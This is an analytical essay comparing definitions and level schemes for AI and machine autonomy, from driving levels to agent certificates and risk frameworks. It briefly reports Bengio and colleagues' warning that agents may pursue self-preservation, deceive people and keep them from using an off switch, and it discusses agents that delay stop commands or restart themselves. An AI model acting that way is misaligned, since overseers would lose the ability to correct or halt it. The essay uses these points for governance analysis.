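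In a glossary entry, the Bavarian research institute bidt objects that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others. The German academy acatech, for instance, calls a system autonomous only if it can achieve a *predetermined* goal without human control or detailed programming. bidt also asks how a machine's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. For example, few buyers would want a delivery robot that could change its goal and stop making deliveries.

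That is a good reason not to build such a robot, but it doesn't justify rejecting the definition. A standard can define a property that nobody wants in a product, and a word for that property would be useful in a rule that forbids it. The practical drawback is that readers used to NIST's vocabulary will misunderstand an ISO/IEC document that calls a system "not autonomous", and may expect a person to be operating it.

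The definition also leaves open what counts as a goal. An agent told to cut a company's travel costs may decide to negotiate with hotels, and then to call one hotel first. These are intermediate goals that the agent chose to achieve the one it received. If they counted, a car that picks a lane to reach an exit would be setting its own goals, and the definition would cover almost everything. The definition makes more sense if "goal" means the purpose people gave the system.

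The top categories of the main taxonomies fall under the four meanings as follows.

| Taxonomy | Top category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's modes of operation | Fully autonomous | No help needed |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | Full autonomy | No help needed |
| BASt | Autonomous mode | No help needed |
| SAE's driving levels | Level 5 | No help needed and no limit on conditions, for driving |
| ALFUS, contextual capability | Highest | No help needed and almost no limit on conditions |
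| Clough | Level 10 | Almost no help needed and almost no limit on conditions |
| Endsley and Kaber | Full automation | No way to intervene |
| Civil aviation guidance | Autonomous aircraft | No way to intervene |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 10 | No help needed, with some choice of goals |
| Baker and Phillips, for spacecraft | Level 5 | Almost no help needed, with some choice of goals |
| ISO/IEC | Autonomy | Own goals |

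The two categories that give the system some choice of goals are borderline, because the system doesn't invent a new purpose in either. Sheridan and Verplank's computer decides whether to do a job at all, and Baker and Phillips's spacecraft sets the parameters of its mission.

### Four systems against the four meanings

The table applies these definitions to an airport shuttle on an enclosed track, a 2026 city robotaxi whose company provides remote assistance, a hypothetical Level 5 car, and an AI agent that books a company's travel and has an off switch.

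| System | No help needed | No limit on conditions | No way to intervene | Own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport shuttle | Yes | No, it has one track | No, if someone can stop it | No |
| City robotaxi | Yes, until it asks for assistance | No, it has a service area | No, if someone can stop it | No, the passenger picks the destination |
| Level 5 car | Yes | Yes, for driving on roads | Depends on its controls | No |
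| AI agent with an off switch | Yes, if it finishes the booking alone | No, it has limited tools and permissions | No, while the switch works | No, unless it can change its purpose |

The shuttle and the robotaxi get almost the same answers, although the robotaxi is far harder to build. "Fully autonomous" can express how impressive a machine is only if the definition takes difficulty into account, as Clough's does.

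The robotaxi's first entry is the most debatable. Božović treats Waymo's cars as Level 4 in an August 2026 article, and SAE's rules allow a Level 4 car to have remote assistance. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE correctly holds that the car still does all the driving, but the car could not have finished the trip without a person's judgment.

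The car therefore needed help if its task was to bring a passenger to an address, but not if its task was only to steer, brake and stop safely. NIST's definition of intervention supports treating the whole trip as the task, since it covers unanticipated human input that a normally fully autonomous machine needs to complete a task. On that view, the robotaxi is fully autonomous on a trip without calls for help, but not on the next trip, when it encounters the bag and needs help.

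NIST's definition of an emergency stop for robots is a helpful standard for judging whether the AI agent's off switch is useful. The stop cuts power to all moving parts and to anything else that could become dangerous. It takes effect at once, overrides every other control, and cannot be altered while it runs. The robot stays off until an operator resets it.

An agent that could delay the command or restart itself would fail this standard. If the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket within a second of choosing it, the switch can prevent only later purchases. Like the power company's supervisor, the travel manager has the right to stop the system but may not be able to do so in time to block a particular decision.

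Stopping immediately is not always safe, so designers have to decide in advance what a system should do when it is told to stop. NIST points out that a drone might use an emergency stop only on the ground, and follow a planned procedure if something goes wrong in flight. Likewise, an AI agent that is halfway through moving a company's records to a new computer may do more damage by stopping at once than by finishing the current file first.

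### Whether fully autonomous systems exist

The Defense Science Board claimed in 2012 that no system is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is. It argued that people supervise every machine to some degree and that its designers build limits into its software. The Board valued unmanned systems for extending what people can do, not for replacing people.

The comparison with soldiers works well if full autonomy means choosing one's own goals. A soldier on a solo patrol may go hours without speaking to anyone, but somebody ordered the patrol, and the soldier must follow rules about when to shoot. A drone is not fully autonomous either, since its operator chose the mission. There are also no fully autonomous machines if the term means operating without any limit on conditions. Even for driving alone, Božović was still explaining in August 2026 why Level 5 is hard to achieve.

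The claim is false under the other two meanings. An airport shuttle needs no help to carry passengers between terminals. The Board's own list of proven but underused technology includes drones that return to base automatically when they lose communication. Until the link comes back or the drone lands, it needs no help and nobody can intervene, so it is fully autonomous in both senses.

The writer at eVTOL News, who calls a machine autonomous only if nobody supervises it, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the Board's. On this view, "supervised autonomy" is an oxymoron, like riding a bicycle alone while a parent holds the saddle. The machine becomes autonomous once the person who would be liable trusts it enough to stop overseeing it.

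The two sides agree more than they seem to, because they use "supervise" differently. The Board counts a commander who assigns a mission and can judge the results as a supervisor, but eVTOL News counts only someone who is able and willing to step in while the machine works. A drone on a long flight might have a supervisor in the Board's sense but not in eVTOL News's.

The difference matters when an official tells the public that no fully autonomous weapons exist. This may be true if "fully autonomous" means that a weapon chooses which war to fight, but listeners may take the statement to mean that someone can always call off an attack. That is false for a "fire and forget" missile. NIST's framework would not help settle the question because its definition of unmanned systems excludes missiles.

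### Arguments against building fully autonomous AI

Some researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous AI. Their arguments differ in which meaning they use, and each supports a different rule.

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face made one such case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control, and that agents which leave people some control offer a better balance of risks and benefits. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. This is a version of "no limit on conditions", but the missing limits are on the agent's actions instead of on weather and roads.

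One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People found the error by checking the warning against other systems. The example is a strong argument for requiring a person's approval before an irreversible act, but a weaker one against agents that write their own code, because the danger came from the possible response, not the computer's flexibility. An agent that writes code inside a sealed test computer could be much less dangerous despite being much more flexible.

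In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents trained with current methods might pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as preserving themselves, and might deceive people to do so. The result could be an irreversible loss of human control. They propose building a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and make predictions without acting in it.

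According to this argument, a system with its own goals may become one in which people have no way to intervene. If that is right, an off switch is not enough protection, since the system may have a reason to keep people from using it. The argument also shows a limit of classifying systems by what their designers intended. The makers of the travel agent may have meant to give it a particular goal and a working off switch, but after training they may be wrong about both. The ISO/IEC definition handles this better than one based on intentions, because it depends on what the system is *capable* of modifying.

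With weapons, people often object to the task itself. The bidt glossary observes that relatives of someone killed by a machine will hardly care whether engineers programmed its behavior line by line or trained it. They will want to know who is responsible. Someone who believes that a person should make each decision to kill would object to any machine that needs no help to kill, even if it has narrow limits, a stop button and a goal that a commander chose.

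The glossary also notes that developers of learning systems in general can't always predict what a system will do in a new situation, even if they have followed the best available methods. In that case, bidt suggests, any negligence lies in putting the system on the market without being able to justify that it is dependable enough. This is an argument for requiring evidence before release, and under it a fully autonomous machine would be allowed if its makers could supply that evidence.

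A ban on "fully autonomous AI" would therefore need to specify which meaning it uses. A ban on every system that needs no help would include driverless airport shuttles. If the ban instead covered every system in which nobody can intervene, it would include the drone that flies home after losing its radio link, which would probably crash without that ability. A rule against agents that can change their own purpose or prevent people from switching them off would allow both machines. That rule would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can see whether a machine has an operator but can't easily tell what goals it might adopt.

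## Classifying AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as searching the web, editing files or running code. Definitions differ on how independent it has to be. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition, that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, that the model directs its own process and use of tools. An assistant that plans its own work but asks permission for every step fits the second definition better than the first. The survey also describes research by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

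Autonomy is easier to change in an agent than in a car. A carmaker has to redesign a Level 2 feature to make it Level 3, but the user of a coding agent may be able to turn off its approval requests in a menu, without changing the model. A classification of agents therefore has to specify whether it covers what the model can do or what people currently let it do.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role at that level.

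| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do | Example from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Request or approve each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the agent's work or take it over | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, pause the agent, ask for changes | Gemini Deep Research |
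| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve important actions, help when the agent is stuck | Devin |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the log, switch the agent off | The AI Scientist |

The paper illustrates the levels with a user's request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user decides to read reports first and look for data later, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes pages on request. At level 2, the user and agent split the work. The agent might read the reports while the user analyzes the data, and if the agent runs into a paywall, the user decides whether to pay for the article.

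At level 3, the agent writes the plan, and a user who dislikes a step has to ask the agent to change it, since there may be no way to take over. At level 4, the agent shows its plan only for information. It asks for a password when it needs one, and before writing the report it proposes a format and waits for approval. A level 3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report. At level 5, the agent gets around every obstacle itself and delivers a finished report.

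The role names can be misleading. For example, the user of OpenAI's Operator is classified as a collaborator, not an operator. More importantly, a level 4 "approver" approves only actions that have serious consequences or that the user listed in advance. Requiring approval for every action is a level 1 control. A manager who hears that an agent has a human approver might therefore assume much closer control than level 4 provides.

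Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever or whatever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialized medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. A level 4 medical agent could therefore get all its approvals from a chatbot. A hospital that wants a human to approve the agent's actions has to check both what the user's role is and who fills it.

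### Autonomy as a design choice

The research example also supports Feng and colleagues' main argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. The model, the tools, the computer and the request are the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

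They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

If autonomy is a choice, a higher level isn't automatically better. Level 1 suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and level 2 suits people who want to practice a skill. Level 4 is useful for work with many small decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they make exceptions for sealed test environments and for work so complicated that a user's involvement would add errors.

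A developer can lower any agent's level of autonomy by adding an approval step. Removing the step is just as easy and raises the level by as much, but it would be a bad idea for an agent that gets half its tasks wrong. The level records the developer's decision, and buyers still need evidence of the agent's capability to judge whether that decision was sensible.

The distinction also matters for AI companies' safety policies, some of which treat an agent's ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a warning sign. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails only because it needs a person to click "approve". The level 4 agent would appear safer on a pass-or-fail test, but Feng and colleagues point out that the risks are similar if a user can supply the missing click.

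### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body would also run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it.

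Other developers and agents could read the certificate, which would help anyone who combines several agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions. Level 5 agents might communicate so little with one another that people would struggle to steer or audit the group.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is an *assisted evaluation*. A tester sets a pass mark, such as 80% of tasks, and runs the agent alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals and refusals, then advice, then more involved help until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

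This test makes an agent's level depend on its capability again. An agent that has no way of asking for help is at level 5 by design, but if it completes 60% of the tasks, it fails the level 5 round. The same agent would pass with easier tasks. The test also doesn't quite provide the evidence that a certificate needs. It finds the least help an agent can manage with, but the buyer of a level 3 agent wants to know that it will consult someone even when it could finish alone. A tester could check that by giving the agent tasks it can easily complete and seeing whether it still asks.

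### Roles named after the AI

Two years earlier, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published a different set of levels, named after the AI's role, in *Levels of AGI* (2023).

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | What the AI does | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Nothing | No such level |
| 1 | Tool | Automates small parts of a task that a human controls | Operator |
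| 2 | Consultant | Does substantial work, but only when a human asks | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Works with a human as an equal | Consultant |
| 4 | Expert | Leads the work, with human guidance | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Works fully autonomously | Observer |

The "consultant" is the AI in Morris's scheme and the user in Feng's. If a contract asks for "consultant-level autonomy", the supplier might deliver an AI that works only on request, or one that runs the project and sometimes asks for advice. "Collaborator" is less likely to mislead because it describes both sides of an equal partnership, but it is level 3 in Morris's scheme and level 2 in Feng's. A contract could avoid both problems by stating what the two roles are, for instance "the agent plans and the user advises".

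The schemes also differ on how capability relates to autonomy. Morris and colleagues think progress in AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible, although lower levels may still be preferable for some tasks. Feng and colleagues object that better models make better agents at every level, not just the highest. These positions are compatible, because a model has to be quite good before it is sensible to let it work alone, and a model that good would also be a better collaborator.

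### Levels based on tasks

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE driving levels to AI. Its levels depend on how many tasks the agent performs and how much the "principal" (the person or group that directs the agent) still has to do.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does | Systems they rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Only what the principal dictates | Directs everything | None |
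| A.1 | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks | None |
| A.2 | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| A.3 | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions | AlphaGo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| A.4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees it in other circumstances | Waymo's cars |
| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing | None |

As with the robot vacuum, the ratings depend on which tasks the rater includes. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, chooses every move without help, but it gets only A.3 because people start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. If the task were just to play Go, AlphaGo would belong at the top level.

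Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same autonomy level but different levels of *efficacy*, meaning how much an agent can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. AlphaGo is at E.1 because it can affect only a simulated game. Claude, which could operate a web browser and send commands to other software, is at E.3. Their other two scales cover the complexity of the agent's goals and the range of its skills. They suggest that an agent at autonomy level A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it.

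Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, go further and measure autonomy entirely by performance. An agent's autonomy is the complexity of the hardest class of tasks that it completes reliably without human help. They measure complexity in steps. Software groups an agent's clicks and keystrokes into small steps with a purpose, such as adjusting the fonts of titles or switching the color theme. A job that consists of those two steps has a complexity of 2. If SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks with k steps, and H is the success rate the user requires, then

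autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

To check the step counts, the team had a language model compare pairs of tasks one level apart. The model rated the task with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

Wang and colleagues use the measure to advise users. For example, if a user wants at least 80% reliability and the agent falls short of that on a job such as programming a learning algorithm, they recommend splitting the job into parts the agent can handle. In the records they analyzed, agents did best in software engineering, but even there the success rate dropped sharply as tasks got longer.

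However, taking the largest k can overstate an agent's autonomy. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step tasks, 70% of three-step tasks and 82% of four-step tasks. If H is 80%, its autonomy is 4, although it is unreliable on three-step tasks. Wang and colleagues require statistical confidence, which guards against lucky results but not against an agent that really is worse at some shorter tasks. A cautious user would stop at the last level before the first failure, which is 2 here. The result also depends heavily on H, since raising it to 90% would reduce this agent's autonomy to 1.

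This is a measure of capability under Feng and colleagues' definition. An agent that can reliably complete 20-step tasks has an autonomy of 20 even if its owner makes it ask permission for each step. The measure is useful for deciding how much permission to give an agent, but not for determining how much it already has.

### Unaided tasks and code changes

AI companies publish similar figures about their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of certain research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on the training of AI models, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code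 for running the models.

Google DeepMind's figures from the same month seem to show the opposite. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. These figures don't necessarily mean that OpenAI's agents work alone 46% of the time and Google DeepMind's only 12%.

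That would be a mistake, because the percentages are shares of different things. One is a share of the tasks that researchers handed to agents, and the other is a share of code changes. The same lab could report both. Suppose its staff give agents 100 tasks, and the agents complete 46 alone and the other 54 with help. Each task produces one code change. In the rest of their work, people make or steer another 283 changes. The lab then has 383 changes, of which 337 involved a person, and

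337 / 383 = 88%

Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they give agents harder tasks because the agents have improved, the share completed unaided can fall.

The length of a task isn't a fixed measure of difficulty either, because it depends on who does the work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee might need much less time. Wang and colleagues count steps partly to avoid this problem. METR also warns that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so results on its two-hour tasks don't extend to every two-hour office job.

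Neither company's figure shows what the agents had permission to do. If a lab required a person to steer every code change, its figure would be 100% however good its models were, and could fall as soon as the lab dropped the rule.

### Code and usage records

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to rate agents by reading the code that connects the AI model to its tools and users, which shows some of what the developers permit. Reading the code is cheaper than testing an agent and avoids the risk that the agent does damage during the test. They rated each agent as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

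| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated from the computer it runs on | Full access to the computer and the internet |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
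| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Some attributes are easy to find. For example, developers who use the software framework AutoGen choose "always", "terminate" or "never" in a setting for human input. Three researchers scored ten applications that use AutoGen. Eight could run any code, and seven never consulted a human, judging by this setting, but all ten kept some record or display of what they did. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so whoever chooses the defaults strongly influences how autonomous the agents are.

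The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Kappa was 0.65 for the human's role but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add their own tools in ways that are hard to trace.

Raters can agree on scores that don't make sense. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one part that consults a human and other parts that do the work without consulting anyone. Yet GraphRAG is in the group that always consults the user and Dream Team is in the group that never does. A single score for the whole application doesn't show which parts consult a human. The raters also had no good way to compare an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click with one that tries several searches before asking.

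Investigators need usage records to see what users do with the controls they have, because code can't show this. These records can include how often an agent asked for approval, what the user answered, and how often the user interrupted it. According to an OpenAI figure reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which the success rate alone would not show.

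Approvals and interruptions should be considered together when measuring human involvement. Suppose an agent performs 400 actions in a week, asks its user for approval 40 times, and the user interrupts it four times. The next week, the user turns off the approval requests and interrupts the agent 12 times over another 400 actions. Human involvement has fallen from 10% of actions to zero if measured by approvals, but has tripled from 1% to 3% if measured by interruptions. Both measurements are correct, because the user has switched from approving actions to supervising them.

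A high number of approvals can overstate users' control, because users may approve actions without reading them, as in the refund example. A week without interruptions could mean that the agent did everything well or that the user wasn't watching. To help tell whether users were reviewing the agent's work, investigators can check how long each approval took and whether anyone had the work open at the time.

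### One coding agent, four sets of permissions

The schemes differ most clearly when the same model has different permissions. Suppose a software company uses the same coding agent in four ways.

1. *Suggesting.* The agent proposes lines of code as a programmer types. It has no internet access, and nothing changes until the programmer accepts a suggestion.
2. *Sharing.* The programmer and the agent plan a bug fix together. The agent works on the programmer's own computer, with internet access, and needs approval for each change. The programmer can take over at any time.
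3. *Delegating.* The agent fixes the bug alone in a container, an isolated environment on a computer. It asks for approval only when it has finished and wants to add the fix to the product.
4. *Releasing.* The agent finds bugs, fixes them and sends the new version to customers without asking. The programmer has a log and an off switch.

Suppose also that tests have shown the agent to be reliable on tasks of up to six steps.

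| Scheme | Suggesting | Sharing | Delegating | Releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, the user's role | 1, operator | 2, collaborator | 4, approver | 5, observer |
| Morris and colleagues, the AI's role | 1, tool | 3, collaborator | 4, expert | 5, agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.1 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 or A.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cihon and colleagues, human in the loop | Lower | Lower | Middle | Higher |
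| Cihon and colleagues, environment | Lower | Higher | Middle | Higher |

The score of Wang and colleagues stays at 6 because the test has its own permissions, regardless of what the company allows at work. The first three rows all rise, but not by the same steps. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the last entry depends on whether a log and an off switch count as oversight. Their definitions also refer to what a system *can* do, so a rater who ignored the company's rules might give the agent the same level in all four cases. However, they say that changing how people deploy a system can change its ratings, which supports the way the levels are applied in the table.

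The two rows from Cihon and colleagues change in opposite directions from sharing to delegating. The agent consults the programmer less, but it loses access to the programmer's computer. A company worried about deleted files might consider the delegated agent safer, even though it has more autonomy in every role-based scheme.

A level 4 autonomy certificate would permit the role that the programmer has in the first three cases. The company might still have to renew the certificate when moving the agent from the programmer's computer to the container, since each certificate covers a particular environment. The company would also have to stop the agent from releasing software by itself, which is level 5. Anyone who could change that permission in a menu could quickly break the certificate's terms, so an inspector would need to check the settings as well as the certificate.

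### Levels in risk frameworks

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) uses the five user roles to help companies assess the risk of their agents. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium, and level 5 as high. An assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including what it can do, how sensitive its data is, and whether people can undo its actions. The assessment places the agent in one of three tiers. Low-risk agents need basic measures such as documentation and logs, while high-risk agents may need outside validation and approval from the company's board.

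Liu and colleagues don't want an average to hide a dangerous feature, so a single score of 3 puts an agent in the high tier, as does level 5. They also use an average of 1.5 across the twelve scores as part of the boundary between low and medium. This average never affects the result, because an agent can't reach it without at least one score above 1, and a single score of 2 already makes the agent medium risk.

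The user's role matters less than its prominence in the framework suggests. Removing the autonomy level wouldn't change the tier of any of Liu and colleagues' seven example profiles.

| Type of agent | Level | Tier | What is enough to put it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | High | Long-term memory, for example |
| Physical agent, such as a robotaxi | 5 | High | Actions that nobody can undo, for example |
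| Tool-using agent | 3 | High | Access to outside systems |
| Decision support | 1–2 | High | Sensitive data |
| Transaction agent | 3 | Medium | Memory and internal data |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | Medium | Memory and internal data |
| Code completion | 1 | Medium | Memory and internal data |

One reason is that human supervision is already one of the twelve dimensions, so a fully autonomous agent gets a 3 there. Another is that risk depends on much besides autonomy. For example, a decision-support program that only advises a doctor can still leak patient records. The framework's approach is sensible, but it means nobody can infer an agent's risk tier from its autonomy level, or the reverse.

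For coding agents, Liu and colleagues add four types of deployment that closely resemble the four cases above: code completion, editing files with approval, long tasks that may skip approvals, and access to live systems. They expect code completion to be low risk, but their worked example puts it in the medium tier because the program stores session history and may process confidential code. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that an assessment describes a system at only one point in time, so they say companies should repeat it after significant changes.

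A snapshot can go out of date even if nobody changes the agent or its settings. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent permitted to trade shares because it performed well in tests under normal market conditions. If the market crashes, those tests no longer justify letting it trade alone. The proposed system would then automatically reduce the agent's authority, for instance by limiting the size of its trades, requiring human approval, or allowing it only to make recommendations. The system could restore that authority when new evidence supported doing so.

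Shajari describes authority along several dimensions instead of using autonomy levels. One change can narrow an agent's permissions in some respects and widen them in others, so the two states can't always be ranked. Each change gets a new version number. If the agent queued an order under version 41 and version 42 has since reduced its authority, the system rejects the order and makes the agent apply again. Shajari has so far tested this only with a simulated broker. The rule would also be useful for the coding agent, which might have a release queued when the company withdraws its permission to release software.
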